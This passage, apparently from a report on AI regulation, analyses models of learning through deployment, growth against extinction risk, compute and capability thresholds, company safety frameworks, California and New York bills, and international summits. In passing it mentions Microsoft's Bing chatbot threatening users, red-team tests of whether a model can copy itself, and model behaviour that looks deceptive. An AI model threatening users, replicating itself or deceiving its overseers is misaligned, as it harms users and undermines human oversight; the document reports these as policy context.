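With *b* = 4 and *d* = 100, that is 8/104, the 7.7% in the two-period example. Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff equation just before it gives a plus. A government that could not learn would allow use only up to *b*/*d*, or 4%. Between 4% and 7.7%, a government that can learn should allow use despite an expected loss in the first period, because of what it will learn.

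When people can't reverse adoption, the effect of being able to learn depends on how optimistic the government was initially. A government that would have adopted AI anyway becomes more cautious, while one that would have refused may allow some use. Partial adoption can then be the best choice. In the two-period example with *p* at 4%, the average loss is 7.04 if half the users get an irreversible model, compared with 8 if everyone or nobody gets it.

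Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay because, in their model, people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Gans calls this "lab learning", and when he puts it into his own model, the extra reason to adopt early disappears. So the two papers differ mainly on how people learn about the danger, and less on whether they can undo adoption.

The assumption that fits depends on the harm. Testers can learn a lot about a model's hacking ability before release by seeing whether it can break into a practice network. They can't test its effects on schoolchildren or jobs this way, because those depend on how millions of people change their behaviour. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. A government could therefore reasonably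 hold back a model over its hacking ability while letting schools try a weaker model from the same developer.

Gans's argument is weakest for rare disasters. If the harm is one very large attack, the first useful observation is the attack itself, and a period without one is little evidence about the risk. His model also has a single decision-maker, although he notes that countries can learn from each other's experience. This chance to learn gives each country a reason to let others go first. Allies who share what they find would have less reason to wait for each other and would be less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

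A small trial can be better than either full release or continued restriction if it reveals the danger faster than it causes damage. In the two-period example with *p* at 5%, where the government can undo a release and learns only through use, releasing the model to everyone leads to an average loss of 5.2, and restricting it throughout leads to a loss of 8. A trial with a tenth of the users lowers the average loss to 4.3 if it is certain to reveal whether the model is hazardous. But if the trial has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a hazardous model, the average loss is 8.1, because the government usually learns nothing and has to keep restricting.

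In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They find that taxes on harm are not enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo start from a similar problem, which is that companies often know more than regulators but want to experiment further, so they have little reason to report their worries honestly. For a regulator who wants the best worst-case outcome, they recommend a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on the amount of experimentation.

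### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, left learning out and asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years *T* to run an advanced AI. Consumption per person grows at rate *g*, and each year brings a chance δ that everyone dies, so the probability of surviving is e^(−δ*T*). Society should stop when

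*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, since Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The ratio *g*/δ is then 10, so society should keep running the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly the happiness from extra money declines as people get richer. Under one common assumption (logarithmic utility), each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness. The value of life then rises slowly, and society should run the AI for 40 years. Over that period, consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction is about one in three.

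Another common assumption is that happiness has an upper limit, however much people consume. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, where an extra dollar loses value faster than in the logarithmic case, society should stop after 4.5 years. By then consumption is 57% higher, and the chance of extinction is 4%. Even infinite consumption would not justify a large risk of extinction, because it would make people only somewhat happier.

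The answer also depends heavily on the risk. If δ is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is less than 6, so society should not run the AI at all under either assumption. Jones admits that he made up both values of δ. Since nobody can currently distinguish an annual risk of 1% from one of 2%, a government can't use the model to decide what to do. But the model does explain why people who agree about the technology might disagree about using it. For example, poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they should accept more risk than rich people.

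Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does, so a large reduction in deaths from ordinary causes could justify a large risk of extinction. This is a serious argument against long delays, though it depends on AI producing the treatments that would prevent those deaths.

The basic model also leaves out the option of pausing to make the technology safer. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added that option and, after a correction to its code in August 2025, reported that a pause was optimal in some cases. Extinction is irreversible and would leave nobody to learn from it, so Gans's case for learning through use doesn't apply to it.

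### The 2025 dispute over evidence

All these models take the probabilities as given. In 2025 researchers argued about what governments should do when the evidence for those probabilities is poor. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published that January, called this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave them unprepared.

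Several American researchers and politicians had already called for stronger evidence before regulation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The same year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published a draft saying that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Their position is attractive because a government that acts on every plausible fear will restrict many harmless things, and companies may stop developing useful ones. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% when it looked as though product liability law might expand.

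Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of harms that have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

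Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They pointed out that five of the 2024 draft's 17 authors had company affiliations that it did not disclose. The draft's website later added that some authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't say which. Readers should have been told, but the affiliations don't make the draft's argument wrong. The historical comparison is also selective, because people remember tobacco, where the danger was real, and tend to forget the alarms that came to nothing.

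Casper and colleagues make their strongest argument by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on selling a model is substantive, while a duty to register it, test it or report accidents is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because those duties produce the missing evidence. Without them, companies may avoid writing dangers down because lawyers warn them that opponents can use internal documents in court.

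They list 15 measures of this kind, including independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and plans for shutting a model down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, an AI safety institute.

Critics might object that the measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to take the most demanding ones. This is a good answer for large companies, but a weaker one for small companies that have promised nothing. Critics might also object that reporting duties lead to bans. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. Lawmakers may misread a report, but they may also misjudge the situation without one.

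The two-period example shows how much good evidence can be worth. Suppose again that *p* is 5% and that people learn only through use. The best all-or-nothing choice is to release the model, at an expected cost of 5.2. If a perfect test could show before release whether the model was hazardous, the government would restrict it only if it was, and the expected cost would fall to 0.4. The test would be worth up to 4.8, more than the cost of restricting the model for one period. Real tests are imperfect and worth less, but many cost far less than a period of restriction.

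By July 2025 the two sides had moved closer together. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*) that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it. When experts disagree about a risk, governments can respond by looking for faster ways to produce evidence. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggested in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* that a scientific consensus could be formed by building on the international safety report, which brought together almost 100 experts. Casper and colleagues would probably support most of this. Neither side settles whether to restrict a model while the evidence is still coming in.

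### Resilience and the time before a capability spreads

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject basing policy on *p*. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) they argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless, because there are no past cases to check them against. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they propose that governments concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a model that helps write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can catch the fraud whether a person or a model wrote it.

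They also argue that keeping AI in a few hands creates its own dangers by concentrating power and leaving everyone exposed if one of those few fails. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, constant investment and sometimes military confrontation, and that it worked as well as it did partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

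Supporters of restrictions can reply that frontier AI has a bottleneck too, in computing power, but it is temporary because other developers eventually reach the same capability. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect limits on the spread of AI to become less practical as the number of developers grows, and note that these limits also block useful applications. They recommend complementing the limits with adaptation, which reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given degree.

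Resilience has its own weakness because it takes time to build. A hospital can't replace its old software in a week, and some harms, such as a new pandemic, could kill many people before the defences worked. Refusing to estimate *p* also doesn't remove the need to judge risks. A government that spends a billion on email filters instead of vaccines has judged which danger is more likely or more serious, even if it never writes down a number.

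Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors permanently is unrealistic and would require authoritarian controls. But a new capability is usually expensive at first and available from only a few developers. She calls the time before it becomes cheap and widespread an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. The buffer's length is uncertain and may differ between capabilities, so a government might have much less time than it planned for.

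A temporary access restriction can give defenders time to prepare before others match the restricted model. In the two-period example, suppose someone else will release an equally capable open-weight model in period two, whatever the government does. Restricting the first model now costs 4 and prevents only the damage in period one, so it is worthwhile if *p* exceeds 4%. But suppose the delay lets defenders cut the damage in period two from 100 to 40, which they would not have done otherwise. Restricting now then costs 4 + 40*p* and releasing now costs 200*p*, so the threshold falls to 4/160, or 2.5%.

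Defenders may need the restricted model to find the flaws they have to fix. If the restriction applies to them too, they may gain little from the delay, and the threshold stays close to 4%.

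## Rules triggered by computing power, capability or use, 2023–2025

A government that wants to hold back a dangerous model first needs a way to identify it. Between 2023 and 2025, American and European lawmakers tried three kinds of trigger: the computing power used to train a model, what the model could do in tests, and what people used it for. Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure but is only loosely related to harm. Governments often find out too late how people are using a model, although use is closely related to harm.

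### The American and European compute thresholds

Developers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can do about 1.9 × 10^20 of them in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 1,000 chips could do 10^25 FLOP in a year, and 10,000 could do 10^26.

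President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of larger models had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected from theft (Federal Register, 2023). They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. Until official guidance appeared, this included tests of whether the model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too, and the smallest one covered could in theory perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

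Crossing the threshold triggered only a duty to report. The order gave nobody the power to stop a training run or a release, so it was the kind of process regulation that Casper and colleagues later recommended. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The order had lasted less than 15 months, too short a time to show whether the reports would have been useful.

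The European threshold has lasted longer, though lawmakers added it late. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, recounts that the AI Act was originally built around AI systems in particular settings, and that lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models after models such as those behind ChatGPT appeared during negotiations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk.

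The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the text of Article 52 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider doesn't need approval before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

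A provider whose model exceeds the EU's threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption suggests. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and how many businesses and people use the model.

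### Why the numbers go out of date

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, which is a big advantage over the other triggers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute costs little to calculate and that cloud companies can help to check it. A threshold also spares small companies, because models that use more compute cost more to train. Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

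Critics object that compute measures neither capability nor risk. The AI developer Cohere argues this in *The Limits of Thresholds*, drawing on work by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Cohere has a commercial interest in the question, but the point is correct, and Heim and Koessler largely concede it. They think Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds. A rough measure can be good enough for deciding whom to question even if it is useless for deciding what to ban. But it has to keep identifying the right models, which is getting harder.

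One problem with a fixed compute threshold is that more and more models cross it. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above that threshold and about 81 above 10^26 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends using compute to find only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, far fewer than either threshold would cover by then.

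The EU could raise its threshold without passing a new law. France and Germany pushed for this to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that the Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year. In April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 after lawmakers amended the Act in July.

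A rule that covered only the top 20 models would avoid covering too many, but a developer starting a training run couldn't be sure whether its model would make the list. A model could also drop off the list without becoming any less dangerous.

More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. A regulator that raised the threshold to keep its list short would then exclude models as capable as those that had worried it three years earlier. Heim and Koessler see good reasons to move the threshold in either direction. A regulator should raise it if the aim is to identify the most advanced models, but lower it if the aim is to catch models with a particular dangerous ability.

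Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. In 2024 they still wanted to leave fine-tuning out of the compute count, because it usually used about 1% as much compute as the main run. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended that regulators by default count all computation that directly changes the deployed model's parameters. They admitted they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

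The hardest problem for the thresholds is the computing a model uses when answering. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have built models that work through a problem at length before answering, and more computing at this point often improves the answers. Someone can also run a model many times and keep the best result. Ansari says that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. Neither the American order nor the EU threshold counts this computing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that the EU cutoff may miss the real source of reasoning models' capability unless officials stretch the phrase "cumulative compute used for training" quite far.

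*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that adds weighted logarithms of the compute used to train a model and the compute it uses per answer. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of another's training compute but ten times its compute per answer would get the same score. But users often decide how long a model works on a problem, so the same model could be above a regulatory threshold for one task and below it for the next. The cost of computing gives some protection, since few criminals can pay for a very expensive attack, but that cost is falling.

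A compute rule also relies on developers to report honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no regime has an independent technical way to check developers' figures or detect undisclosed training runs. A government may therefore miss the models of dishonest companies, which are the ones it most needs to see.

### Licences and if-then commitments

A capability threshold avoids these problems by testing what the model can do, however its developer built it. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring developers to have a licence for the riskiest AI activities. They thought this would probably be too heavy a burden for developers of 2023's models, but might be justified once models could threaten public safety on a large scale. A licence for release would resemble the rules in other dangerous industries. They suggested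 that governments might also need to license development, because thieves can steal a model before release.

According to *Certified Safe* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate. Altman's support made some people suspicious, because large companies can afford licences more easily than their smaller rivals. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in their proposed framework for an AI law, but Congress did not adopt it. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has a classified cyber threshold but does not require licences either.

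A less demanding idea, the if-then commitment, became popular among AI developers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator names a dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire, and commits in advance to specific safeguards if a model reaches it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays deployment, and development too if necessary.

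In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer could then deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get this advice from it. The developer would also have to store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't secure the weights this well should not keep the model.

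The attraction of a tripwire is that people can commit to it without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can make the same commitment, because the first expects to have to do little more than some testing. They still have to agree on how to tell when a model has reached the tripwire.

The ideal test would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group without the model, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks that are about as hard but use a harmless substitute, though this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play a future model over chat, see where amateurs most need help, and turn the conversations into quick tests.

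Most of the tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were much simpler, for example questions about biology or chemistry. They are easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly on them probably isn't dangerous. A model that does well may still not be dangerous, because it might have memorised similar questions or lack practical knowledge that the test didn't cover. Tests can also miss a danger if testers don't find the right prompts or give the model the right tools. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards start when a model gets close to the tripwire.

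A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that companies should pause now because models have already reached tripwires that people might have written in 2020, such as behaviour that looks deceptive. People in 2020 might have picked the wrong warning signs, but a company could say the same of any tripwire it finds inconvenient. That is a good reason to let someone else decide whether a model has reached one.

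### Company frameworks and the pledge to pause

By 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a framework of this kind. OpenAI rated dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. It could deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and further develop only those whose risk was high or lower. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, with stronger security and misuse protection at each level, and promised to pause when it couldn't meet the required protections. Google DeepMind listed capabilities that might require safeguards but decided case by case which safeguards to apply. Sixteen companies had said they would publish frameworks by early 2025.

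The frameworks affected companies' releases. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the tripwire for chemical and biological weapons. In practice, Anthropic acted without having shown that the model was dangerous, which is a much lower bar than Karnofsky's tripwire. It released the model with extra safeguards, a milder consequence than a pause.

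In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic may well be right that, as in the two-ally game, a company that stops alone mostly loses customers to its rivals. If so, a voluntary pledge was never a reliable way to stop a dangerous model. Keeping such a pledge requires no sacrifice until a pause is due, so the years in which companies kept theirs are weak evidence that they would have paused.

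The EU has made safety frameworks part of its compute rules. Providers of models with systemic risk can sign a code of practice that requires them to write a Safety and Security Framework describing how they will assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must also assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking it. Whether a company needs a framework depends on compute, and the safeguards a model needs depend partly on its capabilities. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended, though the companies still do much of the testing themselves.

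### How often an alarm would be wrong

Suppose a government tests 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous, and the test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it will correctly flag 4.5 dangerous models, miss 0.5, and wrongly flag 9.5 harmless ones. Only 4.5 of the 14 flagged models, or about 32%, will be dangerous, because 95 of the 100 models tested are harmless.

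A second test of the flagged models would help a great deal if it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently. It would confirm 4.05 of the dangerous models and 0.95 of the harmless ones, so about 81% of the remaining alarms would be right. But nearly one dangerous model in five would now go undetected. Real tests often share the same weakness, such as poor prompting, so a second one usually helps less than this.

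A compute threshold can help by screening out harmless models before testing. The table shows two cases. In the first, the threshold leaves 20 models to test, including all 5 dangerous ones. In the second, it wrongly exempts one of the 5 from testing.

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One test of all 100** | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% | 0.5 |
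| **Second test of flagged models** | 4.05 | 0.95 | 81% | 0.95 |
| **Compute filter, then one test** | 4.5 | 1.5 | 75% | 0.5 |
| **Filter that misses one, then one test** | 3.6 | 1.6 | 69% | 1.4 |

The filter makes alarms much more reliable only if dangerous models are usually large. If efficient training makes small models dangerous, the last row is more realistic, and its results get worse with every dangerous model below the filter's cutoff.

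A government can be justified in acting automatically on an alarm that is wrong two times out of three. If an alarm is 32% likely to be right, a restriction is worthwhile whenever the loss it causes is less than 32% of the damage it would prevent if the model were dangerous. In the two-period example, restriction caused a loss of 4 per period and a hazardous model did damage worth 100, so the government should restrict every flagged model, including the harmless ones.

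Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks depend on might do a lot of harm, and a mistaken withdrawal would be hard to put right. So the case for automatic action is strongest for steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as delaying a release for a few weeks while a second team tests the model. The government should also set a deadline, or a short delay may go on for months. Someone should look at the evidence before the government does anything more severe. Heim and Koessler similarly suggest that a compute threshold can justify precautionary safeguards, as long as developers can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

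If developers run the tests, automatic penalties also give them a reason to search less thoroughly for prompts that would set off an alarm, because they would lose months of sales if they found one. The 90% in the example would then fall, and the government might not notice.

### Prohibited uses

The EU's first set of use bans applies whatever model somebody uses and however much compute went into it. The AI Act prohibits:

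- manipulating people, or exploiting weaknesses such as their age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
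- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people in public by live facial recognition or similar methods for policing, with exceptions such as searching for kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

Lawmakers wrote these bans before anyone knew how capable later models would be, and the bans apply regardless of capability. For example, a model's test scores don't affect whether an employer's emotion scanner is legal. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the July 2026 amendments gave companies more time to meet some other duties but left the existing bans in force.

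Many technologists think all AI regulation should target uses rather than models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, has compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will build the bomb, so on this view a government should punish whoever builds it rather than restrict the motor. A use ban also protects people from a harmful practice even when the model used is small and old, as in many facial recognition systems.

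The argument works well when the user is an organisation that inspectors can visit and courts can fine. Most of the EU's bans apply to such organisations, including employers, schools, police forces and companies. The argument is weak when the users are anonymous people abroad, who might use a different account for each part of an attack so that no single request looks suspicious.

The case for regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves is weakest when a single misuse could cause a catastrophe. A police force that caught 99 of every 100 fraudsters would be doing very well, and the one it missed would do limited damage. But if 100 people got effective help with a pandemic weapon, the one the police missed could kill millions, and punishing that person afterwards would not undo the harm. To prevent that kind of misuse, a government has to control the model or other things the attacker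 needs, such as synthetic DNA. Ng's comparison of AI to a motor doesn't fit this case because a model, unlike a motor, can explain how to build a weapon.

These two kinds of rule therefore cover different harms, and the EU was right to keep both. Cyberattacks are hard to classify in practice because they can resemble either kind of harm. Most do limited damage and leave a trail that investigators can follow, but a few could shut down a power grid.

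### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

American states had to choose among the same triggers, and California came closest to enacting a law that could keep a model off the market. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modified versions. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have revised the compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares this power with those in the EU Act and the Biden order.

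The bill would have required developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely before they started training. They could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill therefore used compute to decide which developers to cover and capability to decide which models they could release. It set no clear threshold for unreasonable risk, so developers would have had to guess and courts would have had to decide.

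Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He asked for empirical evidence and objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. These are the standard objections to compute thresholds. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure. The bills differed mainly in what they required of developers above that threshold, so the number itself can't have been his decisive objection.

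SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the bill much closer to SB 53. The table shows the amended version.

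| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Mainly developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in annual revenue |
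| **Main duties** | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework, report on each new model, whistleblower protection | Published framework and disclosures to a new state office |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **After a breach** | Court orders; for breaches that caused harm or an imminent threat, fines of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

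Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to stop. For a model that cost $100 million in compute, the fine could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at an amount that is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined. A developer that expects to earn billions from a model won't withhold it to avoid a fine that small. SB 53 may still work through publicity, because customers, investors and employees can see whether a company keeps its commitments.

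SB 53 also depends heavily on what the companies promise. The state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, which turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, seven weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, which the law did not require it to keep.

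## Allies' first attempts to align AI rules, 2022–2025

While lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento argued over triggers for restrictions, governments also sought agreements on AI with one another. From 2022 to 2025 they mostly signed declarations, with no penalty for ignoring them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands also limited sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips. Supporters of the declarations think they build the testing skills that binding rules will need later, while sceptics think only control over supply has changed anyone's behaviour.

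### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The signatories promised to study the risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ by country. They did not promise to restrict anything, and they appointed nobody to check what they did.

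On the second day, ten of those countries, the EU and a group of AI companies went further, without China. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. They also planned to share the results, when it was safe, with other countries where people would use the model. An ally with no frontier developer would benefit because it could rely on tests by the developer's home government, though that government would decide which results were safe to share.

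Britain set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) to carry out such tests. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had promised to let the institute test models before release had not yet done so. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes published results from joint tests they had run before release on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Developers still decided who got access, and other allies got none.

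At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to publish safety frameworks by early 2025. The UK government later added more names to the list. Each company would set its own threshold for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model above it, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. No government had to approve the thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, so Seoul probably had more effect on the other companies.

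The governments promised less than the companies. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition" to create an international network for AI safety science. They listed possible steps, such as sharing information about models and monitoring accidents, but didn't commit to any.

About 60 governments, including China's, signed the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused, for opposite reasons in the Law Gazette's view. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. The Americans gave no official reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse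 to sign international AI declaration*. Some advocates of stricter rules also disliked the declaration. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign such a vague text, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The United States and Britain had gone furthest in testing models before release, but they disagreed with the other governments about what the summits were for. That disagreement explains their refusal to sign better than the burden of the commitments does, since signing would have required almost nothing of them.

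### The Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe convention

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, began talks on AI in Hiroshima in May 2023. That October its leaders published a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a wider group of governments supported putting the code into practice.

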